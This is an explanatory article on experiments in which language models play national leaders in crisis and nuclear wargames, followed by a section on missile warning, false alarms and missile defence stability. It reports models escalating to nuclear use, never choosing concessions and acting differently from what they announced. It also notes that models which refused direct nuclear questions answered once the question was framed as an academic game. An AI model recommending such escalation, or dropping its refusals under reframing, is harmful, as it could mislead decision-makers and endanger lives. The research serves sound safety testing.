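The scenario began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, under naval escort. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played the alliance, and ChatGPT played Russia. The game had five turns, covering about 24 hours, and the players had incomplete information. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, then make one national decision. The scoring formula penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

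When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. It kept up the pressure but stopped short of open conflict.

The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged whether the model behaved plausibly, and there was no numerical measure of success. They recognised its tendency to use deniable pressure, but some specialists thought it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion, which they thought Russia's leaders might do. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation.

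Wolfe concludes that the model created the kind of difficult choices that a human opponent would. However, the institute played the game only once, with no human team playing Russia. The institute could test the claim by showing specialists unlabelled moves by people and the model. A missile defence version of the game could also use firmer measures, such as the number of missiles that got through and the number of interceptors left for a second attack.

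### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have run wargames without human players. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

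In the best-known later experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The actions were described in words, with no numbers to show their order.

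In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, counting a model's game against itself as two games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
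|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one. When a model took a nuclear-level action, including threats and alerts, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. Anyone considering a language model as an adviser on missile attacks should still test it under time pressure, because a model that shows restraint in an unhurried test may not do so when time is short.

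### How the rules shaped the results

Payne's rules rewarded models for escalating. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides also lost some of their forces in fighting, but a model that made a concession while its opponent attacked lost territory.

The rules also included accidents, which gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more forceful, never less. Two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war resulted from such accidents, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* argues that the design of the accident rule influenced the headlines about the study.

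*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a paper by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a different result from a similar crisis. Two AI players in a border dispute avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and in the peaceful games they also set their own goals.

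League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, changing only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. The Arctic game offers some support for their view that the rules matter, since a model told to avoid escalation mostly avoided it.

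In the largest of these experiments, models answered single questions instead of playing games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios. Half were crises in which the model had to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

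In the crises, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent. By contrast, players used nuclear weapons in 20 of Payne's 21 games. Part of the gap arises because each game offers many chances to use them. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models used, the pressure that builds up during a game and the reward for winning.

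Jensen and colleagues also found that a model often changed its answer when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so a setting with less randomness might give more consistent answers. But a consistent model can still give dangerous advice, as Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also recommended nuclear use most often.

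The country being advised also affected the answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

Other changes in wording can affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision and changed only the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused direct questions about nuclear use, but all took part once the researchers presented the decision as an academic game. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a set of 3,604 simulated games about Greenland, coercive wording increased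 escalation in all eight models tested.

A buyer should test a planning tool with the exact wording, language and goals that staff will use, and repeat each question. If a tool recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a single test has an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

### Do simulated leaders predict real ones?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about people. A human wargame shows how players interpret intelligence, argue with colleagues and explain their choices afterwards. Real leaders also have careers, families and fears, which a model only imitates.

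Panda and Reddie suspect that the models escalate partly because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Private discussions about the reasons for restraint rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but League and Dawson's peaceful games suggest that it cannot be complete.

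As with simulated missile attacks, running more games does not remove a bias that every run shares. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. Researchers can compare models with human players or with the calculated best strategy in a simple game, but nobody has records of a war between nuclear powers to check the models against.

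Human wargames have weaknesses too. Organisers can rarely run a game many times, and players tend to act more readily than they would in reality. League and Dawson also argue that future decisions may come from people working with AI, in which case the model's tendencies matter even if they are nothing like a person's. On that view, the crisis experiments are useful for safety-testing possible AI advisers, but they do not forecast what a president would do.

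Panda and Reddie see better uses for AI in games played by people. It could draft scenarios, answer players' requests for information, help them think through an enemy's response, and find patterns in hundreds of pages of notes. A person can check each of these outputs against the scenario or the recording, which is much easier than checking whether a simulated leader is realistic.

### Missile warning and nuclear decisions

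Missile defence is linked to nuclear decisions even if no language model is involved, because the same infrared satellites and radars can guide interceptors and warn leaders of a nuclear attack. The two uses need different standards of evidence. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, M the harm from failing to act against a real attack, and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is the better choice when:

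p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that letting a missile through is 100 times as harmful as wasting an interceptor, and that no friendly aircraft are nearby. Firing is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the missile is real. Now suppose a leader is deciding whether to retaliate before any missile lands, and that retaliating on a false alarm would be 1,000 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack. The leader would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the attack was real. Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate alarm would seldom justify such confidence.

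A track labelled "hostile" for use by an interceptor battery may be far too uncertain to justify retaliation. Software that passes the label to leaders without the probability and evidence behind it could badly mislead them.

The US has long looked for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the launch and radars that detect the missiles in flight. Suppose each kind falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But fusion software may use the satellite's report to make the radar more sensitive in that part of the sky. If the radar then repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, a false confirmation occurs about every 27 years. The network therefore needs at least one confirming source that the first report has not influenced.

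Two Cold War incidents show why separate evidence matters. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile plumes. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

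The 1979 incident also shows the risk of running wargames on operational equipment. Every simulated track needs a label that software cannot remove, and exercise data should not be able to reach leaders' warning displays.

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An automated system could still influence those people through a false alarm or a misleading summary.

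Firing an interceptor can also cause a false alarm in another country. Interceptors launched from Alaska at a North Korean missile could fly towards Russia, whose officers would have only minutes to work out what they were. Advance notice and a working hotline would reduce this risk, but a system that fires automatically leaves less time to use either.

### Does a faster defence make a crisis safer?

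Supporters argue that missile defence can give leaders time to decide. Without it, a president who receives warning of a single missile has to consider retaliating before it lands. If interceptors are likely to stop the missile, the president can wait to find out whether the launch was deliberate, accidental or a false alarm. Tracking missiles and assigning interceptors faster could make waiting safer by allowing a second shot. A defence that protects leaders and their communications also reduces the pressure to retaliate while they still can.

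A missile defence makes a small attack less certain to succeed. This may also discourage a country with few missiles from threatening a city, and reassure allies who doubt that the United States would risk an attack on itself to defend them.

Critics reply that the same defence can threaten another country's ability to retaliate, which is what deters an attack on it. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear missiles and its enemy's defence can stop 15. The defence makes little difference against all 200. But if the enemy strikes first and destroys 90 per cent of them, only 20 remain, and the defence reduces these to 5. Five nuclear explosions might still deter any sensible government, but the country may not want to rely on that.

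A state whose rival has a missile defence could respond by building more missiles and decoys, which could overwhelm the defence. It could also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it receives warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm. A defence that gives one side more time to decide may therefore reduce the time available to the other.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited such defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed protection from smaller states and terrorists. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile asks how the Cold War strategists Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn might have judged Golden Dome's effect on stability, escalation and allies.

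The risk of escalation depends largely on how well the defence works and how well others think it works. The American Physical Society panel's findings suggest that US defences pose little threat to Russia's large arsenal. But Russian and Chinese planners cannot inspect the software, so they have reason to prepare in case claims about AI are true. A defence could therefore fail to protect cities and still encourage a rival to build more missiles. Limiting the number and location of interceptors would make a defence less threatening, although interceptors in orbit pass over many countries and are harder to present as aimed at only one.

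Wargames with human players could test part of this disagreement. Organisers could run the same crisis with and without a missile defence, introduce a false alarm in both, and record how often players on each side retaliate early. Ten games of each kind would be too few, because if players retaliated early in four games without the defence and two with it, chance could easily explain the difference. AI could lower the cost by preparing the scenarios and sorting the transcripts, so that organisers can afford more games with human players.
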